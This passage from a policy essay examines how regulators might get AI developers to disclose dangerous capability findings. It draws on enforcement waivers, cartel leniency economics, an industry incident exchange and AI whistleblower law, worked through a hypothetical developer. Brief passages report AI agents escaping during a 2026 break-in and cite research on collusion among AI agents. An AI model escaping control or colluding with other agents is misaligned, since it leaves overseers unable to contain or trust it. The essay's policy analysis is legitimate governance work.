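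The commission can be lenient about violations that a plant's own staff find. It often doesn't issue a formal citation for a minor violation that the plant has recorded for correction, and it may reduce the penalty for a more serious one. However, each plant's licence limits how long it can operate with faulty safety equipment. If the staff can't repair the equipment in that time, they have to shut the reactor down, even if they found and reported the fault themselves.

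A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so its operator has a strong incentive to describe a doubtful component as working. To counter this, the commission keeps its own inspectors at the plants full time, and they can read maintenance records and talk to staff. An operator that hides a fault is therefore much more likely to be caught than an AI developer whose test results only its own employees can see.

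After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts, including staff from other plants, to assess each site. INPO keeps its detailed assessments confidential, so plant managers can discuss weaknesses without giving material to journalists or lawyers. Operators accept criticism from their peers partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. But outsiders can't easily check how demanding the reviews are.

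AI companies have something like the information-sharing half of this arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the exchange covers threats, vulnerabilities and "capabilities of concern", including those related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. A company could use this channel to tell competitors about a finding, but that is different from letting their engineers visit and question how the tests were done, which is what makes peer review at nuclear plants useful.

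### What a waiver leaves in place

In all of these programmes, the regulator gives up some punishment and keeps the power to make the reporter deal with the hazard.

| Programme | What the reporter can escape | What the reporter still faces |
|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | All or most of the punitive part of the fine | Repaying the gain, correcting the violation, possible lawsuits |
| NASA's reporting system | A fine or licence suspension for an inadvertent violation | A possible record of the violation |
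| FAA voluntary disclosure | A civil penalty | Stopping at once, which may ground aircraft, and a lasting repair |
| Nuclear enforcement discretion | A formal citation, or part of a penalty | Repair within a deadline, or shutdown |

Even if punishment were waived, an AI developer that reports would still lose L from the triggered restriction. Adding L to Kaplow and Shavell's condition shows how little a waiver may achieve. If Larkfield reports, it pays any charge r and also loses L, so it will report only if L + r ≤ pF, or equivalently r ≤ pF − L.

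The restriction costs Larkfield $3 billion, and concealment has a 30% chance of discovery. If the penalty for discovered concealment is $20 billion, concealing the finding has an expected cost of $6 billion, so Larkfield would still report if the authority fined it up to $3 billion afterward. At $10 billion, Larkfield reports only if the authority waives the fine entirely. At $5 billion, immunity is not enough, because it can only reduce the fine to zero and the authority would have to pay Larkfield $1.5 billion to report.

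There may be little punishment to waive anyway, because training a model that turns out to be dangerous, unlike dumping waste, usually isn't an offence. Larkfield has done nothing wrong by making a finding, so it gains nothing from a promise not to punish it for the finding. Immunity helps only if the report would expose a related breach, such as a test the company ran late or an earlier public statement that the model was safe. SB 53's fines for such breaches are too small for a waiver to affect a decision worth billions.

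A waiver could do more to bring in reports of faults that don't threaten the model's release, such as crashed simulations or gaps in monitoring. These are the AI equivalent of Accascina's misheard instruction, and companies may keep them quiet now mainly because they fear embarrassment or lawsuits. The liability protection that Kolt and colleagues propose for developers would be most useful for these faults.

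An authority that copied the EPA's conditions unchanged would exclude the findings it most wanted. The EPA gives no discount for violations found through legally required monitoring. SB 53 makes developers follow their own testing plans, so on a strict reading most capability tests would count as required and their findings would not qualify. The EPA's exclusion for serious danger would have a similar effect, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is a serious danger by definition. An AI rule could instead exclude developers that had already allowed harm or had ignored a known danger.

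The 21-day limit runs from discovery, so Larkfield could say that it hadn't discovered anything while its staff were still recording the result as inconclusive. A deadline that ran from the first score above a set level would leave less to argue about. It would also require the company to report some false alarms, which it would accept more readily if reporting them carried no penalty.

The comparison with aircraft and reactors also depends on how a restriction ends. An airline knows it can fly again after it completes an inspection. Larkfield would be in a similar position if it knew that a specific set of safeguards would let it resume work in three weeks. If nobody knew how to make the model safe, the restriction would have no clear end, and the record of these programmes gives little guidance on whether companies would report in that case.

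### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a technology industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a reporting system for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would let organisations learn from each other's AI security incidents in confidence. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the plan. The alliance has over 120 member organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

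Members would report incidents to the exchange, which would look for common causes and publish recommendations. Members would also have to notify others by set deadlines, including 72 hours for customers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Linux Foundation argues that organisations now tend to investigate such incidents internally, so others don't learn from them. The crash of TWA 514 exposed the same problem. If OpenAI had acted on the signs its own team noticed in May, an exchange like this could have circulated a warning about escaping agents in the spring of 2026.

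Despite its name, the exchange deals mainly with incidents. Larkfield's finding would probably not qualify, because the model hasn't attacked anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange covers more of the relevant information, but fewer companies belong to it.

Accascina supports the idea of SAFE but thinks it lacks the independence that made him willing to report to NASA, a public body that neither regulates pilots nor sells anything to airlines. SAFE's member organisations would run it, and governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He argues that members would end up deciding what counts as an incident and what the public may know, and that concern for their reputations could influence both decisions. He would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but it would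 not have the final say on publication.

He doesn't want governments to take over the exchange, and he accepts that industry can build it faster. But he worries that the exchange's categories and working habits will be fixed by the end of the pilot and slow to change later. He compares this with the management of internet addresses, where it took until 2016 to settle questions of international legitimacy that had been open since 1998.

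A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a different objection in the article's comments. He said pilots report because they get limited immunity in return, and he doubted that lawmakers would offer the same to AI companies after a summer in which AI agents escaped. He added that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports, while an AI oversight body would know only what companies chose to tell it. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

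Flores's objection is harder to answer. An industry group such as SAFE can choose a neutral chairman, but only a government can promise that regulators won't use a report and that courts won't order its release. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, and its design questions include whether a regulator should run the system and how the law should treat reports.

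Even with a neutral custodian and legal protection, NASA's method would suit some AI reports better than others. Removing a pilot's name works because thousands of people send reports every month and the lesson rarely depends on who sent it. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so if a report described an unusually dangerous one, readers could narrow the source to a few companies even without a name. But the custodian could publish a trick that defeats many companies' safeguards without revealing who reported it.

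A capability finding is about a particular model, and nobody can contain that model without knowing which one it is. If the custodian names the model to the authority, the authority can impose the restriction, so Larkfield still has its reason to keep quiet. If the custodian withholds the name, Larkfield can report without losing anything, but the authority will know only that a dangerous model exists.

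## Whether a reward for reporting first would work in AI

Waiving a fine does little for a company whose main loss comes from the restrictions that follow its report. Competition authorities faced much the same problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. A member that confesses gives up its share of the cartel's profits, even if nobody punishes it. Authorities get members to confess by offering the best terms to the first one that comes forward, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

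### How cartel leniency works

Suppose three cement makers fix prices. Each expects to earn another $30 million from the cartel. The authority has a 10% chance of proving the case by itself, and it would then fine each firm $100 million. If all three stay silent, each expects to gain $20 million. A firm that confessed would lose the profits and pay the fine.

The authority now offers to waive the fine for the first firm that confesses. That firm ends up with nothing, which is worse than the $20 million it expects if everyone stays silent, so a waiver alone doesn't break up a cartel whose members trust one another. But if another member confesses first, a firm that stayed silent loses $100 million. Confessing is therefore the better choice if a firm thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that another member will confess first. Each firm also knows that the other two are making this calculation,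 which gives it another reason to confess quickly.

The United States has offered leniency since 1978, but at first a firm could escape criminal sanctions only by coming forward before an investigation opened. In 1993 the Justice Department extended the offer to firms that cooperate during an investigation, as long as the department can't yet prove its case (Motta and Polo, 2003, *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*). Firms filed 17 applications before the reform, about one a year, and one or two a month afterwards (Harrington, *Leniency Programs*). The reform may not account for all of the increase, because the United States had also revised its federal sentencing guidelines in 1991.

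The European Union followed in 1996 and also gives smaller discounts to firms that confess later. A European case against truck makers shows how much the order of confession can matter. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. The European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion, with reductions for some based on when and how fully they cooperated.

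Discounts for later confessions bring in more evidence, but they also make firms less afraid of being second. If a cement maker could still halve its fine by confessing second, it would confess first only if it thought there was more than about a 29% chance that another cartel member would confess before it did.

### The risk of making cartels cheaper

Reducing fines for firms that confess also makes it cheaper to break the law, so a rise in confessions doesn't prove that leniency is working. Motta and Polo model firms that decide whether to collude, and whether to confess if the antitrust authority reviews their industry. Suppose the authority reviews 20% of industries a year and proves its case against half of the cartels it reviews. With a fine of $100 million, a colluding firm expects to pay $10 million a year. If the authority offers a fine of $30 million to any firm that cooperates,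 colluding firms accept whenever they are reviewed, since fighting the case would cost them an expected $50 million. Their expected fine falls to $6 million a year.

Some firms that wouldn't have risked a cartel when the expected fine was $10 million might do so at $6 million. In the model, they can plan to confess at every review and go back to fixing prices once the case closes. But every review of a cartel now succeeds, and the authority no longer spends months proving the case. If it uses the time saved to review a third of industries instead of a fifth, the expected fine returns to $10 million.

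Motta and Polo conclude that the benefit of leniency outweighs the harm when an authority lacks the resources to prevent cartels outright. But leniency fails if the authority has so few resources that firms don't believe it could prove anything. They also find that no firm would come forward if leniency were offered only to firms not yet under investigation, since those firms have no particular reason to worry.

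Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, would go further and use the other members' fines to reward the first firm to confess. In the cement example, that firm would collect $200 million. It would confess even if it trusted the others completely, because the reward is ten times what it expects to gain from staying in the cartel. In theory, such a scheme can deter cartels entirely with finite fines. Motta and Polo think that paying firms that have colluded is generally impossible for political reasons.

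### Evidence from experiments and cartel cases

Economists can't count hidden cartels, so they have created artificial ones in the lab. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, put 156 students in Amsterdam into groups of three. In each of at least 20 rounds, every student chose a price from 101 to 110, and whoever chose the lowest earned the difference between that price and 100. If all three charged 110, they earned 3.3 points each, but a student who charged 109 while the others charged 110 earned 9.

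A control group couldn't discuss prices. In the other groups, the students formed a cartel if all three agreed to discuss them. Some of these groups could do so without risking a fine. Others faced a 15% chance per round of being detected and fined 10% of their revenue. A third set faced the same risk, but its members were offered leniency for reporting their own cartel. The first to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid in full. Groups formed cartels 47% of the time when there were no fines, 27% with fines alone and 13% with fines and leniency. Under leniency, somebody undercut the agreed price in 97% of cartels, and no cartel lasted more than one round.

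In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 students in Stockholm and Rome play a different version in pairs. A student could undercut a partner and report the cartel before the partner saw the price. In one treatment, a student who reported alone also collected the partner's fine.

| Rules | Share of periods in which a cartel existed |
|---|---|
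| No enforcement | 96% |
| Fines only | 58% |
| Fines, with a waiver for reporting | 26% |
| Fines, with the partner's fine as a reward | 23% |

The reward hardly reduced the number of cartels below what the waiver had achieved, but it brought prices down to the competitive level. Most of the cartels that still formed were attempts to profit by betraying the partner. With only a waiver, the surviving cartels were unusually stable, and average prices were no lower than with no enforcement at all. Hinloopen and Soetevent had instead found that surviving cartels were fragile. Leniency reduced the number of cartels in both experiments, but its effect on the surviving ones remains unclear.

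Students in both experiments could communicate only through a structured exchange of prices. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek let students talk freely and found that leniency had little effect. Executives can talk about anything, so they can make promises and reassure a nervous partner.

Outside the laboratory, *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) studied every federal cartel prosecution in the United States over 20 years. If leniency works, discoveries should jump when it begins, as existing cartels confess, and later fall as fewer new ones form. Miller's results are consistent with better detection and deterrence after the 1993 reform. This is the best available evidence that the American programme reduced the number of cartels, although it relies on a model to infer what happened to undetected cartels.

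European results are weaker. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) summarises a study by Brenner of 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter after 1996, but Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected. Another study cited in the paper found that self-reports increased after 2002, when the Commission clarified how to qualify for full immunity and opened it to ringleaders. Firms may have been unwilling to confess until they knew what they would get in return.

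### Why fewer firms now confess in Europe

Leniency applications in Europe have fallen considerably in recent years. One explanation is that immunity from fines doesn't protect a firm from lawsuits by its customers. Lufthansa revealed an air cargo cartel and paid no fine, but Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues report that the German railway company Deutsche Bahn soon sued it for €1.76 billion. A 2014 European directive made such claims easier to bring.

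Bodnar and colleagues tested this explanation in the laboratory. Hinloopen and colleagues report that, in this test, the threat of private damages discouraged people from forming cartels but made existing ones more stable. The added stability disappeared when the person who reported didn't have to pay damages. The United States has struggled with the same problem. In Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency* (2019), John Taladay discusses why a law called ACPERA, which limits the damages that cooperating firms owe, isn't working.

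The fall has other possible causes. Fewer firms may be forming cartels, although Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2021 that only someone with a very hopeful view of human nature would think cartels had nearly disappeared. Marvão and Spagnolo blame "leniency inflation", in which so many members of each cartel receive discounts that no firm needs to hurry to report.

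Like a waiver that leaves an AI developer's restriction in place, Lufthansa's immunity still left it exposed to a large loss.

### Whether AI developers share a secret

Cartel leniency depends on several firms knowing about the same offence. Motta and Polo assume that every member holds minutes, letters or faxes that could prove all the others guilty. But normally only Larkfield's own staff know about its finding. If no one else can report it, a reward for reporting first is just a lighter penalty for confessing, and Larkfield can wait as long as it likes to claim it. Finding a dangerous capability usually isn't an offence either, so there may be no penalty to reduce.

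Developers that have reached the same capability could race to report it, but only under certain rules. Suppose Larkfield and two competitors have each found that their models can break into well-defended networks. If a competitor reports its own model and has to stop work, Larkfield may benefit. Larkfield has a reason to report first only if a competitor's report would lead the authority to examine similar models, and if the first developer to report would fare better than the others. Under the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, one developer's report would pause its competitors too, but Larkfield would gain nothing by reporting first if the pause hurt every developer equally.

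Competition law would also make it hard for companies to set up such a system on their own. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output without hearing any justification. Even separate contracts with a common auditor would carry some risk, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Felstead thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would largely remove the problem, but sees no sign of one. A government is therefore better placed than an industry group to reward the first company to report.

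Employees and outside evaluators can also make a finding a shared secret if they are free to speak. An evaluator that has tested Larkfield's model may know as much about the result as Larkfield does, but if the evaluator's contract forbids it to tell the authority, Larkfield has little reason to fear that it will.

An authority might start a race to report by opening an inquiry. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* presents a model in which cartel members don't know how strong the authority's case is, and some confess even when the authority has no chance of finding hard evidence. An AI authority that heard rumours about a new cyber capability could question every leading developer and offer better terms to the first that reports a finding. This would stop working if developers learned that such inquiries rarely find anything.

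Developers already talk to one another about capabilities of concern through the Frontier Model Forum, which could help or hinder a race to report first. If Larkfield shared its finding there, its competitors might report it. That would put Larkfield under pressure to report before they did, but Larkfield might instead stop sharing its findings.

### When the fear of being second is enough

Suppose an authority offers to shorten the restriction for the first developer that reports, so that reporting first costs Larkfield $2 billion instead of $3 billion. If Larkfield stays silent and another developer reports, Larkfield faces the full $3 billion cost of the restriction plus a $3 billion penalty for keeping quiet, a total of $6 billion. If nobody else reports, silence has an expected cost of $0.5 billion, because the authority has about a one in twelve chance of discovering the finding itself.

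Let s be the chance that someone else reports first. Silence then has an expected cost of 6s + 0.5(1 − s) billion dollars. Reporting costs $2 billion, so it is cheaper than silence when s is above 1.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 27%. Reporting can therefore be cheaper for Larkfield even if it thinks that nobody else is likely to report first.

Two competitors could provide that chance. If each had the same finding and an independent 15% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 28%. But if Larkfield thinks each competitor has only a one in three chance of having reached the capability, that figure drops to about 10%, and Larkfield stays silent. A race among competitors therefore gives a developer the weakest incentive to report when it is well ahead, which is when the authority would learn most from its finding. Larkfield's own staff could still raise the chance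 of disclosure enough. If eleven people each had a 3% chance of revealing the finding, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be about 28%.

The threshold also depends on a large penalty for being second. With fines as small as those in SB 53, being second would cost Larkfield little more than the $3 billion restriction, so it would report only if it thought the chance of someone else reporting first was above about 60%. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a related theoretical result for cartels. Leniency can backfire if fines are low and an authority moves its staff to cases that begin with a confession, because firms that keep quiet then have less to fear.

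Other results they review are more encouraging for AI. In one experiment, leniency reduced cartels even though the authority would never have found any itself, so the fear that a partner will report can be enough to deter them. In theory, uncertainty about the future can also make the race to report much stronger, because each member may report now in case another does so later. AI developers face uncertainty too, since they can rarely be sure how soon a competitor will catch up.

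A race could also encourage testing. Larkfield originally skipped its test because honest testing would have cost it more than the $0.4 billion the knowledge was worth. If reporting first costs $2 billion, a 20% chance of a finding has an expected cost of $0.4 billion, so Larkfield breaks even. Skipping the test now has an expected cost too. If a dangerous model at Larkfield has a 30% chance of being restricted because of someone else's report, that cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × $3 billion, or $0.18 billion. Larkfield therefore tests and reports. This works only if the authority can test Larkfield's model itself, since a developer that skipped the test has no results to give it.

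### What the first reporter could receive

SB 53 gives nothing extra to the first developer that reports. Idowu and colleagues apply leniency to a different AI problem, collusion among AI agents. They would protect the first agent that reveals the collusion from sanctions and give less protection to those that reveal it later. To reward AI companies in a similar way, an authority could shorten the first reporter's restriction, review its safeguards sooner, forgive its earlier breaches or pay it.

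The table compares these rewards for Larkfield. Being second still costs Larkfield $6 billion, and staying silent costs it an expected $0.5 billion if nobody else reports. The figures for priority review are based on the assumption that the $3 billion restriction lasts twelve weeks and that going to the front of the queue saves three of them.

| Reward | Cost of reporting first | Chance of being second above which Larkfield reports |
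|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 45% |
| Immunity for six breaches of SB 53 | About $3 billion | 45% |
| Priority review | $2.25 billion | 32% |
| Restriction shortened by a third | $2 billion | 27% |
| Payment of $1 billion | $2 billion | 27% |
| Payment of $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Any chance |

A shorter restriction is a powerful reward but the most dangerous one. If Larkfield needs twelve weeks to make its model safe, letting it resume after eight leaves the public exposed for the other four. A developer could also rush to report before it understood the hazard, to get the shorter restriction. An authority could avoid this by keeping the full restriction for everyone and penalising concealment more heavily. To keep the threshold at 27%, being second would have to cost Larkfield about $9.7 billion.

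Priority review seems the safest way to save Larkfield time, because the company would still have to meet the same safety standard as everyone else. The reward is worth most when reviewers are scarce, but that is also when they are most likely to hurry. Developers could abuse it by filing thin reports on every new model to reserve a place in the queue. Since 2006, the European cartel programme has allowed firms to improve their case after an initial declaration. An AI authority could similarly hold a place for two weeks while the developer finished its tests, and release the place if the tests didn't confirm the finding.

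**Immunity for earlier breaches.** Immunity would leave the full restriction on the hazard in place, but companies might take their other duties less seriously if they expected to be forgiven later. A developer could skimp on required tests for years, then confess once it had a finding to exchange for immunity. A study of cartel enforcement by Marvão gives some reason for concern, since it found that repeat offenders received larger reductions in their fines. An authority could grant each company immunity only once. Immunity from fines as small as SB 53's would hardly affect Larkfield's decision.

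A large enough payment would persuade Larkfield to report even if it did not fear that someone else would report first. Spagnolo's scheme funds the payment with fines on the other cartel members. If Larkfield is the only developer with a finding, there is nobody to fine, so taxpayers would have to give $2.5 billion to a company that had built a dangerous model. A smaller developer might lose only $0.2 billion from a restriction, so the same payment would leave it $2.3 billion better off. It might then train a dangerous model to collect the reward, much as students in the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues formed cartels to betray their partners.

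Any of these rewards could also tempt a developer to use a report against its competitors. *Strategic leniency* (2020) distinguishes three ways firms might exploit cartel leniency programmes: punishing a member that broke the agreement, leaving a cartel, or reporting one that does not exist in the hope that rivals will be fined. A lagging AI developer could exaggerate a finding about its own model so that the authority would investigate the leader. If few people used its model, the developer would lose little from restrictions on it. Before restricting anyone else, the authority would need to confirm the finding and test the other models separately.

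A cartel authority may need only one good confession, because the first firm's evidence can convict the rest, but an AI authority needs a report from every developer, since each model is a separate hazard. Once a competitor has reported, a developer facing a $3 billion penalty for having kept quiet may try harder to hide its own finding. The authority could give the other developers 30 days to report without that penalty. But Larkfield would then lose only $3 billion by being second, so it would report first only if the chance of a competitor beating it were at least 60%, up from 27%.

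## Whether employees will report what a developer conceals

Larkfield's competitors may never learn what its tests found, but some of its employees must know, because they run the tests and write up the results. Any of them could tell an authority. Employees can therefore raise p, the chance that someone discovers the concealment, even if no regulator ever inspects the company.

Employees' reports can be useful even when they don't deter concealment. Suppose Larkfield's staff raise p, the chance that a hidden finding is revealed, to 60%, and that its being revealed would bring the full $3 billion restriction plus a trivial fine. Hiding the finding then has an expected cost of about $1.8 billion, which is still less than the cost of reporting it, so Larkfield hides it. But there is a 60% chance that the authority finds out anyway and can act to contain the model.

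### What an employee needs

To report a concealed finding, an employee has to know about it and understand what it means. She also needs someone she can lawfully tell, protection from retaliation, and a reason to accept the damage to her career. She may stay quiet if any one of these is missing. For example, a tester who knows all about the finding may have signed a contract that forbids her to disclose it, or an engineer may have full legal protection but never have seen the test result.

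The law can't prevent every loss an employee might suffer by reporting. A court can order Larkfield to take an employee back, but it can't make other companies in a small industry want to hire her. Many AI employees also own shares in their company. If the restriction cut Larkfield's value by $3 billion, an employee who owned 0.02% of the company would lose $600,000 by reporting, even if nobody retaliated.

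An employee may also doubt that a report would achieve anything. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, and people who distrust the government may have been more likely to take part.

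Authorities need employees to come forward because a company under investigation can be slow to provide information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office has publicly encouraged anyone with relevant information to come forward.

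### Exit agreements and dismissals at OpenAI

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking.

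California has since limited such agreements through SB 53, which bars frontier model developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Larkfield could no longer make a safety tester's equity depend on her not reporting such dangers to the attorney general. It could probably still pay her not to criticise it in a newspaper, because SB 53 doesn't list journalists or the public among the people she may tell.

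Dismissal is now the more visible threat. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases discourage other staff from raising concerns because almost nobody can prove retaliation.

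In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

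The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave a joint account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive about accidentally opening a sensitive email. The letter argues that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get people fired, everyone at the company "is left guessing where the line is".

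Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to punish people who mishandle secrets, especially when those secrets could help someone steal a dangerous model. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. But the dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because colleagues who can't see those grounds may assume the dismissals were retaliation.

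Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives responded to the case by asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and to continue the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as evidence against self-policing, though he was unlikely to side with the company because his organisation exists to help whistleblowers.

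Some OpenAI employees are willing to speak up. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues reveals nothing confidential and is much safer than reporting a secret finding alone.

### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its main protections to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who measures whether Larkfield's model can break into networks would probably qualify, but a salesperson who overheard the result would not.

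A covered employee may report if she has reasonable cause to believe that her company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not stop her or retaliate against her.

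Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. That law protects them if they report that Larkfield has violated SB 53, but not if they report a dangerous model when Larkfield has broken no rule. The table shows how this applies to Larkfield.

| What the employee knows | Does the law protect a covered employee's report? | Does it protect another employee's report? |
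|---|---|---|
| Larkfield made a finding and publicly denied it | Yes | Yes |
| Larkfield made a finding and stayed silent without breaking any rule | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial | Probably not |
| Larkfield stopped testing early, in breach of its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Larkfield stopped testing early, as its framework allows | Only if she already has good reason to believe there is such a danger | Probably not |

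The second row matters most, because SB 53 doesn't require Larkfield to report a finding promptly. A covered employee can tell the state something the company may lawfully withhold. Ganz and Koch think this puts the responsibility for reporting on the wrong people, since the company loses nothing by staying silent, while an employee who reports risks her livelihood.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that such a danger or violation exists. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. Anonymity may give little protection in practice, because if only six people saw the score, Larkfield's managers would have a good idea who had complained.

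The channel could still make concealment riskier. Larkfield had recorded its result as inconclusive. If an employee anonymously reported it as a finding, and the report reached the directors within three months, it would be evidence that the directors knew about the danger. Executives would also find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them.

If Larkfield fires a covered employee after she reports, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. Larkfield then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If Larkfield says it fired her for opening a file without permission, but her colleagues had opened similar files and kept their jobs, it would struggle to meet that standard.

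A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider the effect on other employees who might want to report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. But the clause that lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation doesn't mention retaliation, so the employee may have to do most of the enforcement herself.

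### The argument over who should qualify

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Ganz and Koch say that legislators removed protections for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. Developers can therefore use non-disclosure agreements to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a danger the developer has ignored. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer might persuade a court that the law covers some contractors.

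Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds consultants, external auditors and most of a company's other staff to the list of people the law doesn't protect. She also thinks the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is too high and will lead to expensive litigation. The law doesn't specify back pay or damages, and it leaves unclear whether an employee may report to a member of Congress.

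Luskin is right that companies will argue over each of these words, but her claim that an employee needs more than a good-faith belief could make the test sound harder than it is. The employee has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not that a catastrophe is likely, and for the internal channel a good-faith belief is enough.

The narrower text has some advantages. Safety staff can judge better than a salesperson whether a test result is alarming, so the attorney general should receive fewer mistaken reports. Fewer people are protected for passing on dangerous details. The high threshold also keeps ordinary workplace disputes out of a system meant for catastrophes, and other employees can still report violations of the law.

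These are better arguments for limiting what people may report, and to whom, than for leaving out contractors. A contractor who runs the same test as an employee knows as much about the result. Suppose twenty people know about Larkfield's finding and only eight count as covered employees. If each of the eight has an 8% chance of reporting it and each of the others has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one reports it is about 55%. If the law protected all twenty and each had an 8% chance, the chance of at least one report would be about 81%. The penalty needed to make Larkfield report would fall from $5.5 billion to $3.7 billion.

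### Federal and European alternatives

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The last of these could include a concealed finding even if no law required the company to report it.

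| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Covered employees; others only for reporting violations | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Outside recipients | Attorney general or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees; damages not spelled out | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
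| Forced arbitration | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| Reward | None | None |

An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if she had no final decision within 180 days. The bill would also bar companies from using contracts to take these rights away. It would help outside evaluators less than its mention of contractors suggests, because it protects people from retaliation by whoever pays them. If Larkfield hired an evaluation company, that company could not punish its own staff for reporting, but Larkfield might still be free to hire a different evaluator next time.

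Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the chairman of the committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

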